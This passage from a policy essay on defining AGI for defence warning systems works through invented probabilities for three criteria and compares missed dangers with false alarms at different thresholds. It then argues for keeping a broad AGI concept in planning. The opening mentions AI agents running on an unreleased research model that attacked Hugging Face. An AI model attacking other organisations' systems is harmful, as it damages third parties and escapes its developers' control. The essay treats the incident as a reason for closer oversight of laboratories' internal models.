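This is good advice for a school or hospital deciding what to do with existing products. Defence officials also need to know about systems that nobody has deployed. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a policy limited to deployed systems would not have covered them. To address that problem, a government needs to watch laboratories' internal models more closely, which it can do without mentioning AGI.

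### A worked example: missed warnings and false alarms

Suppose an agency bases a warning on the three criteria. It estimates the probability that a rival's best system will meet each one by a certain date: 0.8 for data-seeking, 0.6 for question-setting and 0.3 for self-improvement. These numbers are invented.

If the criteria are independent, the probability that the system meets all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.144. They probably aren't independent, because a more capable model is likely to be better at everything. But the probability of meeting all three can't be higher than 0.3, the probability of the least likely one, and the probability of meeting at least one can't be lower than 0.8, the probability of the most likely one.

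The table compares a case in which the three criteria are independent with a "nested" case, in which every system that improves itself also sets questions, and every system that sets questions also seeks data.

| The agency warns if the system meets | Probability if independent | Probability if nested |
|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | 0.144 | 0.3 |
| At least two | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| At least one | 0.944 | 0.8 |

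Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact and still put the chance of "AGI" at 14% and 94% because they define the term differently. Discussing the definition might narrow the gap, but more intelligence about the rival would not.

The agency also needs to know how often a system that meets the criteria is dangerous. Imagine 100 possible futures that follow the nested pattern. The system is dangerous in 25 of the 30 futures in which it meets all three criteria, 10 of the 30 in which it meets exactly two, 5 of the 20 in which it meets one, and 2 of the 20 in which it meets none. The rules then perform as follows:

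| The agency warns if the system meets | Correct warnings | False alarms | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | 25 | 5 | 17 |
| At least two | 35 | 25 | 7 |
| At least one | 40 | 40 | 2 |

The strict rule raises few false alarms but misses 17 of the 42 dangerous systems. The loose rule misses only two, but half of its alarms are false. With these numbers, the strict rule is best if missing a dangerous system is less than twice as bad as a false alarm, the middle rule is best if it is two to three times as bad, and the loose rule is best if it is more than three times as bad.

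The harm from a false alarm depends on how the government responds to the warning. If experts spend a week examining the evidence, a false alarm wastes a week, so the agency should use the loose rule. If the government attacks a data centre, a false alarm could start a war, and even the strict rule is too loose because one in six of its warnings is wrong. An agency should therefore have several thresholds, with stronger evidence required for more drastic responses, rather than one definition of AGI that triggers them all.

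Every version of the rule misses the two dangerous systems that meet none of the criteria. One might be a narrow model that finds weaknesses in power grids when an officer tells it to. A direct test of hacking ability would detect it, so the agency should test for dangerous capabilities whether or not it also watches for the three behaviours.

Real agencies don't know any of these numbers. They also have to consider losses that are hard to see, such as useful research that a hasty rule prevents. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument for caution can justify almost any amount of spending if officials take it far enough. Working through the example at least requires an agency to state how much worse it thinks a missed danger would be than a false alarm.

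### The case for a broad concept

Defence planners still have a use for the concept of AGI, even if named capabilities make better warnings. A list of thresholds covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, and a model that stayed below all of them might still take over most of a headquarters' work. That would affect how armies train officers, how many they need and who is responsible for a bad decision. Planners would be more likely to consider those changes if they thought about general ability, as section 1535 requires the Pentagon's committee to do.

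A broad concept also allows people who disagree about definitions to work on the same problems. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies by starting from two shared needs: people must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and competing powers must remain stable enough to make that possible. Neither need depends on the exact year a system becomes AGI or on whether it chose its own questions.

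The danger is that officials will take a concept that is precise enough for planning and use it for decisions it is too vague to support, such as whether to attack a rival. One precaution is to write the same plan under several definitions. A defence staff could assume a system at the median adult's level, then one that outperforms every expert, then one that nobody controls, and see which preparations appear in every version. Backup communications and better biological surveillance would probably be useful in all three cases. A plan to bomb data centres would make sense in one or two at most, so its supporters should have to show that the system they want to target fits the definition they are using.
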